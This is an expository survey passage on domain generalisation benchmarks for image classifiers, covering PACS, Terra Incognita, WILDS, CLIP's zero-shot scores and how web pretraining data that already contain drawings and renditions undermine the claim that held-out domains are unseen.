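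Li and colleagues also had an argument that does not depend on scarcity. People recognise a dog in a photograph, a cartoon, a painting or a sketch, so a "more human-like model" should do the same. On this view, PACS tests an ability and doesn't need to resemble any particular use, just as an eye chart doesn't resemble what people look at all day. But opticians use eye charts because the results indicate how well people see in ordinary life. Evidence would be needed that PACS results are similarly informative about ordinary use, since robustness to one kind of change often fails to carry over to another.

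The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because cartoons are not an unseen domain for them. Most people have seen thousands of drawings since childhood, often with someone naming the animals. The human ability to recognise drawings is a good reason to test models on them, but a weaker reason to keep drawings out of the training data.

### Terra Incognita

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera barely changes, and no photographer frames the animal or waits for good light. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used such images to test whether a classifier works in places that were not in its training data. They randomly selected 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images, from a collection covering 140 locations. The images show 15 classes of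 animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, or no animal.

Beery and colleagues also chose at random which locations to hold out. Ten locations supplied the training images, one was used for validation and nine for testing. At the training locations, they set aside the images taken on odd days to measure in-domain accuracy. The test locations are therefore a random sample of domains, although from a small population. They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same and only the surroundings would change.

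A network pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 19.1% of the animal images from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Much of the error therefore came from the difficulty of finding a small animal in a large scene, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Cropping removes most of the background but does not remove differences in lighting, camera angle or camera type.

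DomainBed's version of Terra Incognita keeps only four locations, so it loses much of this advantage. Like PACS, it has three source domains and one target. Results on it also depend heavily on how researchers choose hyperparameters. ERM scored 46.1% with training-domain validation and 53.0% with the oracle rule, a much larger difference than on any of the four main benchmarks.

### WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including some with text, code or molecules. Three of the image datasets cover wildlife cameras (iWildCam), hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images (FMoW). The last two columns of the table give the scores from ordinary ERM training, first without the shift and then with it.

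| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | Metric | In-domain (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 323 cameras | 203,029 | 182 | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | 2 | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 5 world regions, 16 years | 141,696 | 62 | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The size given for FMoW is the sum of its training, validation and test sets. An overview in the same paper gives 523,846 images, which does not match that sum.

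The iWildCam cameras are in several countries, and Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. If accuracy varied as much between cameras as it does between DomainNet's six domains, the average over the 48 test cameras would estimate accuracy on new cameras with a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 8.3 points for DomainNet. The estimate would also apply to a definite population, the cameras in this collection.

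The F1 score of a species is high only if the classifier finds most of its images and is usually right when it names that species. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. At new cameras, macro F1 falls by 16 points but accuracy falls by only about four, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so how serious the problem looks depends on the metric. About a third of the images are empty, and these count heavily towards accuracy but hardly at all towards macro F1.

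The task in Camelyon17 is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer. Five hospitals in the Netherlands each contributed ten slides. Koh and colleagues cut these into overlapping patches, so the almost half a million images come from only 50 slides. Three hospitals supplied the training data, one the validation data and one the test data.

The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% is probably larger than usual for a move to a new hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most unusual, and accuracy at the validation hospital was 84.9%. The in-domain figure is also inflated because its test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and some overlap. In the experiment with one added slide, the difference was 12 points instead of 23, although a single slide may be too little to remove the shift's full effect.

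In **FMoW**, a network has to recognise how people use land, for instance as a shopping mall or a school. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. On images from the earlier years, it was 69.1% accurate in Africa, well above its average of 59.7%. On images from the later years, accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, while every other region stayed above 55%. When half of the training images came from 2013 or later, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, the in-domain figure in the table.

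Testing only a change of region would not have revealed this, and testing on later years but reporting only the average would have shown a drop of less than seven points. Koh and colleagues note that the African images contain fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, which may explain part of the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had criticised domain generalisation for ignoring information such as place and time, which is available in many real problems. FMoW includes both, so a method could use the tendency of neighbouring places and years to be similar.

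These gaps don't show how large distribution shifts usually are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in performance. They also examined object recognition in driving footage from different locations. This shift is realistic and close to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's example of self-driving cars in different cities, but it did not lower performance much, so they left the dataset out.

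### Whether method rankings carry over to practical shifts

WILDS also offers a direct check on whether the usual benchmarks predict which methods work in practice. CORAL, which aligns the features of different domains, beat ERM on all four of the main benchmarks in DomainBed. On the three practical datasets, its results were mixed:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
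| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Scores on Camelyon17 vary a lot between training runs, but Koh and colleagues averaged over ten runs, so the standard error of the difference between CORAL and ERM is about 3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of almost 11 points. The networks and tuning procedures differed from DomainBed's, and the Camelyon17 networks were not pretrained. Still, a hospital that had chosen CORAL for its scores on PACS and OfficeHome would have had a worse detector than if it had used ERM.

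Choosing hyperparameters on held-out domains worked better than it had in DomainBed. On Camelyon17, validating on a new hospital gave 70.3%, against 65.8% for validating on the training hospitals, and on iWildCam the figures were 31.0 and 29.8. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are the reverse of DomainBed's results for ERM. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because their datasets tend to have more domains, while DomainBed's are fewer and can be very different from one another. Performance on cartoons is a less reliable guide to performance on sketches than performance on one camera is to performance on another.

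### ImageNet progress and practical tasks

Researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so it also matters whether better ImageNet networks are better at practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 types of network with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%. They used six datasets that specialists had collected for a purpose, instead of gathering images from the web. For the networks above 70% on ImageNet, they fitted a line to the relationship between the two scores:

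| Task | Training images | Gain per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images of cells | 22,582 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| Skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 |

A gain of 0.11 means that a network ten points better on ImageNet scores about one point higher on the camera-trap images. On four of the six tasks, the increase is half a point or less.

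A flat line could just mean that a task is too easy to separate the networks. This is true of the satellite images, where most networks exceed 99%, but not of the eye images. Larger input images, stronger augmentation and additional data clearly raised scores on the eye images, while a ResNet-152 did no better than a smaller ResNet-50 with the same improvements. The winning entry in a public competition scored even higher.

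Earlier work had found consistent gains on 12 datasets, all of which came from the web, according to Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt. Two of the 12, PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101, are among the four domains of VLCS. Differences in the number of classes or training images do not seem to explain the contrast between the web datasets and the practical ones, because Fang and colleagues also saw the earlier pattern on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. For every practical task except the satellite images, accuracy on the other practical datasets helped somewhat to predict performance, beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicted.

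This study did not test domain generalisation, because each network trained on images from the task itself and the camera-trap images came only from familiar locations. Its results are evidence that web images are a poor stand-in for other kinds of image when researchers choose a network, whether or not there is a shift between training and testing.

### Household objects in different countries

Ordinary objects also look different from place to place. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on two datasets for which people around the world photographed and labelled things in their homes. DollarStreet has about 38,000 images in 96 classes from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 images in 40 classes from six world regions.

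For each extra point on ImageNet, the models gained an average of 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.50 on ImageNet-R. The best models were 73 points better than the worst on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, but only 19 points better on DollarStreet and 34 on GeoDE. Someone who judged progress by renditions, as PACS and DomainNet encourage, would have greatly overestimated the improvement on household photographs. Labels that are hard to guess from a picture may explain some of the difference, since they would limit even the best models' scores on DollarStreet.

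Accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa. On DollarStreet, the gap between the two regions averaged 14.5 percentage points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Richards and colleagues stress that the DollarStreet gap was more than three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa.

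That comparison makes the trend look worse than it is, because a model that gets little right anywhere cannot have a large gap between regions. Better models did improve on African images, but more slowly. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in the two regions. The safer conclusion is that progress on the standard benchmarks did not close the gap on either dataset. In an early experiment, retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative images reduced the gap by more than two-thirds, so the choice of training data can make a substantial difference.

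### What the practical datasets leave out

Camelyon17 and the wildlife datasets are more realistic than DomainNet but narrower. Camelyon17 has one yes-or-no classification task on one kind of tissue, and the wildlife datasets contain only animals, while DomainNet's 345 classes cover far more of what a general image classifier might have to recognise. The kinds of variation are also narrow, so a method that copes with differences in how hospitals stain their slides may not cope with a new camera angle.

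The usual protocol also requires every domain to have the same classes, which is often unrealistic. A camera in a new country will photograph species that no training image contains. Koh and colleagues removed such images from the iWildCam test set, so the drop in the table does not include the effect of new species. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes its dataset as the first designed to test models in a new region with different species. *WildIng* (2026) used images from the African savanna, with 46 classes, and from the American Southwest, with 16. Few wild species can live in both places, so a benchmark that kept only the shared classes would have few classes.

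*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy can fall sharply in a new region because of new backgrounds and unseen species. Its solution combines a general animal detector with a small set of labelled images from the new region. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended the same approach for cartoons. Even wildlife monitoring, one of the best examples of a practical need for domain generalisation, can therefore sometimes use target data.

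### Broader test suites in 2026

Some researchers now combine the older benchmarks with practical ones. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (Chaves, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses eight datasets with 49 domains and between 4 and 365 classes. Six contain everyday images or wildlife: PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, NICO++, ImageNet-R and Terra Incognita. The other two are medical, with skin lesions in FedISIC and retinal images in RetinaDomains.

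Chaves and colleagues' method, SCORE, fine-tunes a separate copy of CLIP on each source domain and combines the copies into one model without further training. The table shows its accuracy on held-out domains, using the largest of their three versions of CLIP. The next column shows the accuracy of models trained on the target domain itself. For the medical datasets, the figures are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

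| Dataset | SCORE, target held out (%) | Trained on the target (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 90.6 | 91.6 | 1.0 |
| PACS | 98.6 | 99.9 | 1.3 |
| NICO++ | 86.5 | 88.1 | 1.6 |
| OfficeHome | 91.3 | 96.2 | 4.9 |
| DomainNet | 68.3 | 81.6 | 13.4 |
| RetinaDomains | 41.1 | 60.8 | 19.7 |
| FedISIC | 46.8 | 67.9 | 21.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 61.2 | 88.6 | 27.4 |

Methods' scores differ most on the three datasets from practical settings, followed by DomainNet, and now hardly differ on PACS. The eight merging methods that Chaves and colleagues compared all scored between 98.5% and 98.6% on PACS, but between 28.7% and 51.7% on the skin lesions.

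The methods also ranked differently on the medical images. Task Arithmetic, which adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy, had the lowest score on DomainNet (30.6%) and the highest on the retina images (42.8%). Its low score on DomainNet may be due to tuning, because Chaves and colleagues kept the strength of the added changes fixed and describe the method as sensitive to this setting. SCORE had the best average over the eight datasets, 73.0%, against 72.5% for TIES, the next best. But on the skin lesions it was almost five points behind MagMax, so a clinic should look at the medical results rather than the average.

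## What the scores mean for models trained on web-scale data

SCORE, the method with the best average in Chaves and colleagues' comparison, starts from CLIP, as do many other recent methods. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which include many drawings, paintings and cartoons. Holding out the PACS sketches tests an ImageNet-pretrained network on a kind of image it has rarely seen, but CLIP has probably trained on millions of drawings. The same accuracy can therefore mean different things for the two networks.

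### How CLIP classifies without task training

CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that turns text into vectors. During pretraining, they learn to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and a different image's caption.

To classify pictures, a researcher writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Li, Min and colleagues give the probability of class $c$ for a picture as

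$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

where $s_c$ is the cosine between the picture's vector and the vector of the description of class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and a PACS picture has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.24 with "a photo of a horse" and 0.20 with each of the other five descriptions. The probability of dog is then $e^{(0.27-0.24)/0.01}=e^{3}$, or about 20, times that of horse, and comes to about 95%.

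CLIP can classify images zero-shot, using the task's class names but none of its training examples. A method that fine-tunes CLIP on three source domains should at least beat the zero-shot score. Otherwise, fine-tuning on those domains has not improved on the original model.

### Scores on the benchmarks

In *SHED*, Gan and Wei (2026) compare zero-shot CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method, which had a higher average than the eight other fine-tuning methods they list. Figures are percentages except in the last column.

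| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP fine-tuned with ERM | SHED | SHED minus zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 1.4 |
| VLCS | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 3.7 |
| OfficeHome | 82.0 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 5.7 |
| DomainNet | 57.5 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 6.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 33.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 29.1 |

On PACS, training with ERM on three source domains does no better than not training at all. Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera images, is the only one of the five benchmarks on which the source domains make a large difference. With a larger version of CLIP, SCORE did better than SHED on OfficeHome and DomainNet, but slightly worse on Terra Incognita.

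SHED tries to remove style from a picture's vector. It computes the average vector of each source domain and subtracts it from the vector of every picture in that domain, so that what remains should mostly reflect the class. The domain of a test picture is unknown, so SHED estimates the averages of many possible styles from written descriptions and weights them by how well they fit the picture. Someone has to write that list of styles, which is another way for knowledge of likely target domains to influence the results. Without fine-tuning, the subtraction raises CLIP's accuracy on DomainNet from 57.5% to 60.0% but lowers it on VLCS from 81.7% to 79.7%, perhaps because the VLCS domains have no distinct styles to remove.

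Some methods use no source images. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports an average of 83.3% on the four main benchmarks with a large version of CLIP, while TPT, a method from 2022, scored 84.1%. SHED, which uses all the source images, averages just under 84% on the same four datasets, though probably with a smaller network.

The averages hide large differences between DomainNet's domains. Li, Min and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of 82.9% on real images, 70.1% on clipart, 62.6% on sketches, 61.7% on paintings, 46.4% on infographics and 13.7% on quick drawings. The ResNet-50 in DomainBed had reached 18.8% on infographics and 12.2% on quick drawings, so web pretraining has more than doubled accuracy on infographics but added only 1.5 points on quick drawings. Part of the gain on infographics may come from CLIP's ability to read text, since infographics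 often contain the name of their subject. SHED raises accuracy on quick drawings only to 21.3%, although Peng and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 66.8% when it was trained on them.

### Which benchmarks are near their ceiling

The room left for improvement depends on the best accuracy anyone could reach. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, estimated this by fine-tuning an open version of CLIP on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, and testing it on the rest. They also tested 12 ways of training on the source domains alone. These are the accuracies in percent:

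| Dataset | Zero-shot | Best result without the target domain | Trained with the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| OfficeHome | 85.4 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| VLCS | 82.4 | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| DomainNet | 59.5 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 33.2 | 58.5 | 92.4 |

PACS is no longer a useful test of methods that start from CLIP. The same seems true of OfficeHome, but a larger CLIP model trained on the target domain reached 96.2% in Chaves and colleagues' experiments, so OfficeHome can still separate methods that use larger networks. DomainNet leaves seven points of room for improvement here and 13 in Chaves and colleagues' results.

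The gap on VLCS may be impossible to close, because many of its pictures fit more than one label. Teterwak and colleagues took pictures that CLIP scored as a poor match for their label, and checked 100 from each range of scores by hand. They discarded 12.4% of VLCS, more than of any other dataset, and attributed this to mislabelling. But in their check, only 9% to 33% of the VLCS pictures in the discarded ranges were mislabelled. In most of the others, CLIP was presumably responding to something else in the picture, such as the street around a car.

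The gap on Terra Incognita is different because the animals are recognisable. A network trained on pictures from the target cameras gets 92.4% right. Some of CLIP's zero-shot errors may come from the class names, since the class for pictures without an animal is called "empty", and "a photo of an empty" describes those pictures poorly. Fine-tuning removes that problem, but accuracy is still more than 30 points below that of the network trained on the target cameras.

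CLIP dates from 2021, and much stronger models can now answer questions about pictures. There seem to be no published classification accuracies for the leading multimodal models of 2026 on any of the five datasets. The closest recent test is in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026), which showed models pairs of PACS images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of the photographs and 92.3% of the sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 92.7% and 86.5%. Sketches are still the hardest domain, but a model can fail this test and still classify both pictures correctly.

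An older study, *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023), took more care over whether its test images were new. It includes "unseen" variants of PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, made with ControlNet, a tool for steering image generators. In its case studies, GPT-4V handled many of these images but failed on some complex ones. Even when a cartoon is newly generated and so cannot be in a model's training data, the model may have trained on thousands of similar cartoons.

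### ImageNet pretraining as an earlier leak

The doubt about whether a held-out domain is really unseen is older than CLIP. Yu and colleagues' comparison of linear probing and fine-tuning had already suggested that ImageNet-pretrained networks owe much of their accuracy on photographs to pretraining. Yu and colleagues also measured how far each target domain lies from ImageNet, using the feature distance FID:

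| PACS target domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing minus fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 104 | +0.3 |
| Art painting | 128 | −14.3 |
| Cartoon | 149 | −26.6 |
| Sketch | 210 | −31.2 |

The further a domain is from ImageNet, the more the network gains from learning new features on the source domains. OfficeHome shows much the same pattern, as fine-tuning beat probing only on Clipart, its furthest domain from ImageNet. On four target domains that closely resemble ImageNet, accuracy rose as Yu and colleagues froze more of the network's layers, which limited how much it learned from the source domains.

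They recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised ones, which a network learns from pictures without labels. With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning again beat probing on OfficeHome, by 57.3% to 43.4% for a ResNet-50. But the self-supervised networks had learned from ImageNet's pictures, so using them removes only the labels from the leak. Random weights would remove the whole leak, but the network would be nearly useless. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the benchmarks and got 36.3% on PACS, 17.2% on OfficeHome and 7.6% on DomainNet. On VLCS it reached 55.2%, not far above the 48% that a program would score by always answering "person".

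Yu and colleagues also recommend testing one network on several target domains, to reduce the advantage of tuning hyperparameters on target images. In the standard protocol, each target domain gets its own network and settings, so a researcher who looks at the target images can fit the settings to them. Yu and colleagues measured the advantage as the difference between choosing settings on target images and choosing them on source images. On the quick drawings, real images and sketches of DomainNet, it fell from 0.82 points when each domain could have its own settings to 0.53 when all three had to share. On the grass, outdoor and water domains of NICO++, it fell from 1.26 to 0.72. The change is easy to make and clearly an improvement, but it doesn't affect what the network learned in pretraining.

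### Copies of test images and images in the same style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways pretraining data can undermine a test. Sample contamination occurs when the data contain the test images themselves or near copies of them, such as a copy of a particular PACS giraffe sketch. Domain contamination occurs when the data contain other images in the same style, such as a million other pencil sketches.

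Teterwak and colleagues confirmed sample contamination by finding exact copies of benchmark images in LAION-400M, the public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures on which their version of CLIP was trained. The contamination does not seem to matter much. They split each benchmark by how closely each image resembled its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. Accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the close matches and 95.6% for the rest, and on VLCS it was slightly lower for the close matches. Close matches had a larger advantage on OfficeHome (86.8% against 78.3%) and Terra Incognita (60.6% against 42.9%).

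In 2023, Mayilvahanan and other researchers directly tested the effect of having near copies of test images in the training data. They started from LAION-200M, the roughly 200 million pictures left after near duplicates are removed from LAION-400M. They removed the pictures most similar to those in six ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and trained CLIP on the remaining 187 million. The model still did well on the test sets, so near copies could not be the main reason for its accuracy.

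This is weaker evidence that CLIP generalises to new domains than it first seemed, because removing the near copies of test sketches leaves all the other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, about 12 million pictures, were still renditions.

### A version of CLIP trained only on photographs

To find out how much those renditions matter, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a large collection without any. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by texture. Pictures that kept fine texture, including photographs and very realistic computer graphics, counted as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, tattoos on a visible arm and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous. One person did all the labelling, at up to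 1,000 images an hour, but when two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and kept two, one for recognising natural images and one for renditions. They made both strict enough that 98% of the validation images each accepted were correct. At that setting, the first missed 59% of the natural images and the second missed 65% of the renditions, but enough remained because they had 200 million pictures to choose from. They put 57 million pictures in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

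The same classifiers identify 8% to 14% of LAION-200M as renditions, depending on how strict they are, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. A held-out sketch domain is therefore close to unseen for an ImageNet-pretrained network.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on a random 57 million pictures from LAION-200M. They also trained it on two mixtures of the same size, in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. They tested each network on five sets of photographs and seven of renditions, five of them from DomainNet. These are the average accuracies in percent, on the original test sets and on versions from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

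| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs, original | Renditions, original | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random pictures | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions falls by 46% on the original test sets and 55% on the cleaned ones, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The network trained on LAION-Natural is therefore not a worse classifier in general. Effective robustness is likewise much lower on renditions but unchanged on photographs. In the mixtures, adding only clear renditions restores the accuracy, so the drop was not caused by LAION-Natural's lack of ambiguous pictures.

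This is the most direct evidence that CLIP's scores on sketches and cartoons come largely from having sketches and cartoons in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate the point a little when they write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, because a network trained on photographs still got 22.0% right on the original test sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones. The test sets have hundreds of classes, so guessing would give less than 1%. Some of the network's accuracy may come from renditions that the classifier failed to filter out of the training data. On a separate set of test pictures, 5% of those the classifier accepted as natural were something else, and if even 1% of LAION-Natural consisted of drawings, it would contain 570,000 of them.

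All of the networks used the same small vision transformer architecture, and none trained on more than 57 million pictures, while commonly used versions of CLIP trained on at least 400 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scale because the relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million pictures as for 57 million. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the training sets they compared differ in size by only a factor of 14, and the networks were fairly weak, with accuracies below 40% even on photographs. They also studied only one boundary between domains, so their results don't show how much CLIP's accuracy on other domains, such as satellite images, depends on having images from those domains in its training data.

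### Mixed domains in DomainNet

To test their classifiers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also labelled 1,000 pictures from each DomainNet domain by hand. Several of the domains turned out to be mixed:

| DomainNet domain | Natural (%) | Rendition (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 83.6 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Infographic | 13.4 | 72.0 | 14.6 |
| Painting | 10.1 | 79.5 | 10.4 |
| Clipart | 4.8 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
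| Sketch | 2.4 | 94.2 | 3.4 |
| Quick drawing | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Scaled up to the full dataset, these shares mean that about 19,000 pictures outside the real domain are photographs or look like them. A researcher who holds out the real images still trains on these pictures, which make up about 4.5% of the source data. When paintings are the target instead, about one test picture in ten is a photograph, and the source domains contain well over 100,000 photographs.

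Both effects make the shift look easier than it is, by an amount that depends on the network. The table of accuracies for the LAION networks shows that cleaning the rendition sets lowered the score of the network trained on natural images by 4.2 points, but that of the network trained on random pictures by only 1.1. ERM on DomainNet trains on photographs and renditions together, so it should be closer to the network trained on random pictures, and the error probably has little effect on how methods rank.

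Automated counts are less trustworthy than hand counts. At their ordinary settings, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers labelled 9.8% of the images in ImageNet-R as natural, while the hand count was 2.2%. The researchers relied on the classifiers' figure when they called ImageNet-R considerably contaminated, and the hand count does not support that description.

### Images that pretraining covers badly

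Retraining CLIP without a particular style takes a lot of compute, and for most domains nobody has a suitable classifier. Teterwak and colleagues use a method that needs less compute, an alignment score that measures how well pretraining has covered each test picture. The score is the cosine similarity, before any fine-tuning, between the picture and the description of its correct class, the same quantity $s_c$ that CLIP uses to classify. They treat pictures scoring between 0.21 and 0.4 as well covered and those between 0.15 and 0.21 as poorly covered. They discard pictures below 0.15 because of wrong labels, and pictures above 0.4 because these often contain the class name as text.

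They then trained each method on the full source domains and scored it on the two groups separately. CLIPood, which fine-tunes CLIP and averages the new weights with the original ones, had the best overall average among the methods. These are its accuracies in percent, next to those of zero-shot CLIP and of a network that also trained on the target domain:

| Dataset | Well covered: zero-shot | CLIPood | With target | Poorly covered: zero-shot | CLIPood | With target |
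|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 81.4 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| VLCS | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| OfficeHome | 88.9 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 48.1 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| DomainNet | 74.9 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 26.3 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 36.8 | 63.5 | 93.4 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 83.2 |
| Average | 79.0 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise. The drop from 84.7% to 57.1% overstates the support for this conclusion, for two reasons. First, zero-shot accuracy on the poorly covered pictures is almost bound to be low, because the score that defines the group is the one CLIP uses to classify. Second, these pictures are harder in themselves, since even the network trained on the target domain lost 15 points on them. In most of the datasets, the labelled object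 tends to be smaller in poorly covered pictures. An automatic description of the painted "horses" among them was "bulls", which suggests that some wrong labels remain.

The table also supports a more favourable view of fine-tuning. With Terra Incognita excluded, CLIPood beats zero-shot CLIP by about half a point on the well-covered pictures and by more than seven points on the poorly covered ones. Fine-tuning on the source domains therefore does help, mostly where pretraining had left a gap. Counts of individual pictures in PACS show the same pattern. On the well-covered pictures, CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones, while on the poorly covered pictures it corrected 62 and introduced 15. The overall number of correct answers fell because almost 90% of the pictures are well covered.

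An average over all of PACS hides this completely, which is the best reason to report the two groups separately. Separate scores would also have shown that progress on the poorly covered pictures had stalled. MIRO combined with plain weight averaging, both from 2022, scored 57.2% on those pictures, level with CLIPood.

The split depends on the model that produced the scores, so it could be of little use for other models. Teterwak and colleagues tested this on PACS and OfficeHome with OpenAI's original CLIP and with DINOv2, which was trained without text. Both lost about as much accuracy on the poorly covered pictures as the model that produced the scores. They attribute this to all three models being trained on similar web data, but it would also happen if the pictures were simply difficult.

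### What a user needs to know

If CLIP gets 96% of PACS right, a developer who wants to label cartoons has little reason to care whether it learned to recognise cartoon dogs from photographs or from other cartoons. On this view, a test that withholds drawings from pretraining measures performance in a situation that no longer arises in practice. Yu and colleagues concede that their own safest proposal, evaluating networks trained from scratch, could leave a large gap between the test and real deployment.

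The argument is sound as long as the developer's pictures are of a kind common on the web. In that case, a high score on PACS shows that the model can do the job. But it isn't evidence that the model would cope with a kind of picture its training data lack. Researchers built these benchmarks to find that out, and a hospital or a wildlife project would want to know it.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026) shows how much the two cases can differ. It compares models on two datasets of short action videos. In HAC, humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions, and each group is a domain. In EPIC-Kitchens, people film eight kinds of action from their own viewpoint in three kitchens. The trained methods use video and sound from the source domains, while CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model, are not trained on the task.

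| Model | HAC: humans, animals, cartoons (%) | EPIC-Kitchens: three kitchens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version, zero-shot | 91.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, zero-shot | 74.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, zero-shot | 87.0 | 35.7 |
| ERM | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| Best specialised method on each dataset | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| Trained on the target domain | 92.8 | 71.1 |

On HAC, CLIP comes within two points of a network trained on the target domain. Its biggest advantage is on cartoons, where it scores 83.9%, against 54.8% for the best specialised method. In the kitchens it does far worse than ERM, although a change of kitchen seems a much smaller shift than one from people to cartoons. Part of the reason may be that CLIP compares still images with text, and opening a cupboard looks much like closing it in a single frame. Another may be that film from a cook's own viewpoint is much rarer on the web than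 cartoons are. The larger of the two Qwen models did worse in the kitchens than the smaller. Both are from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

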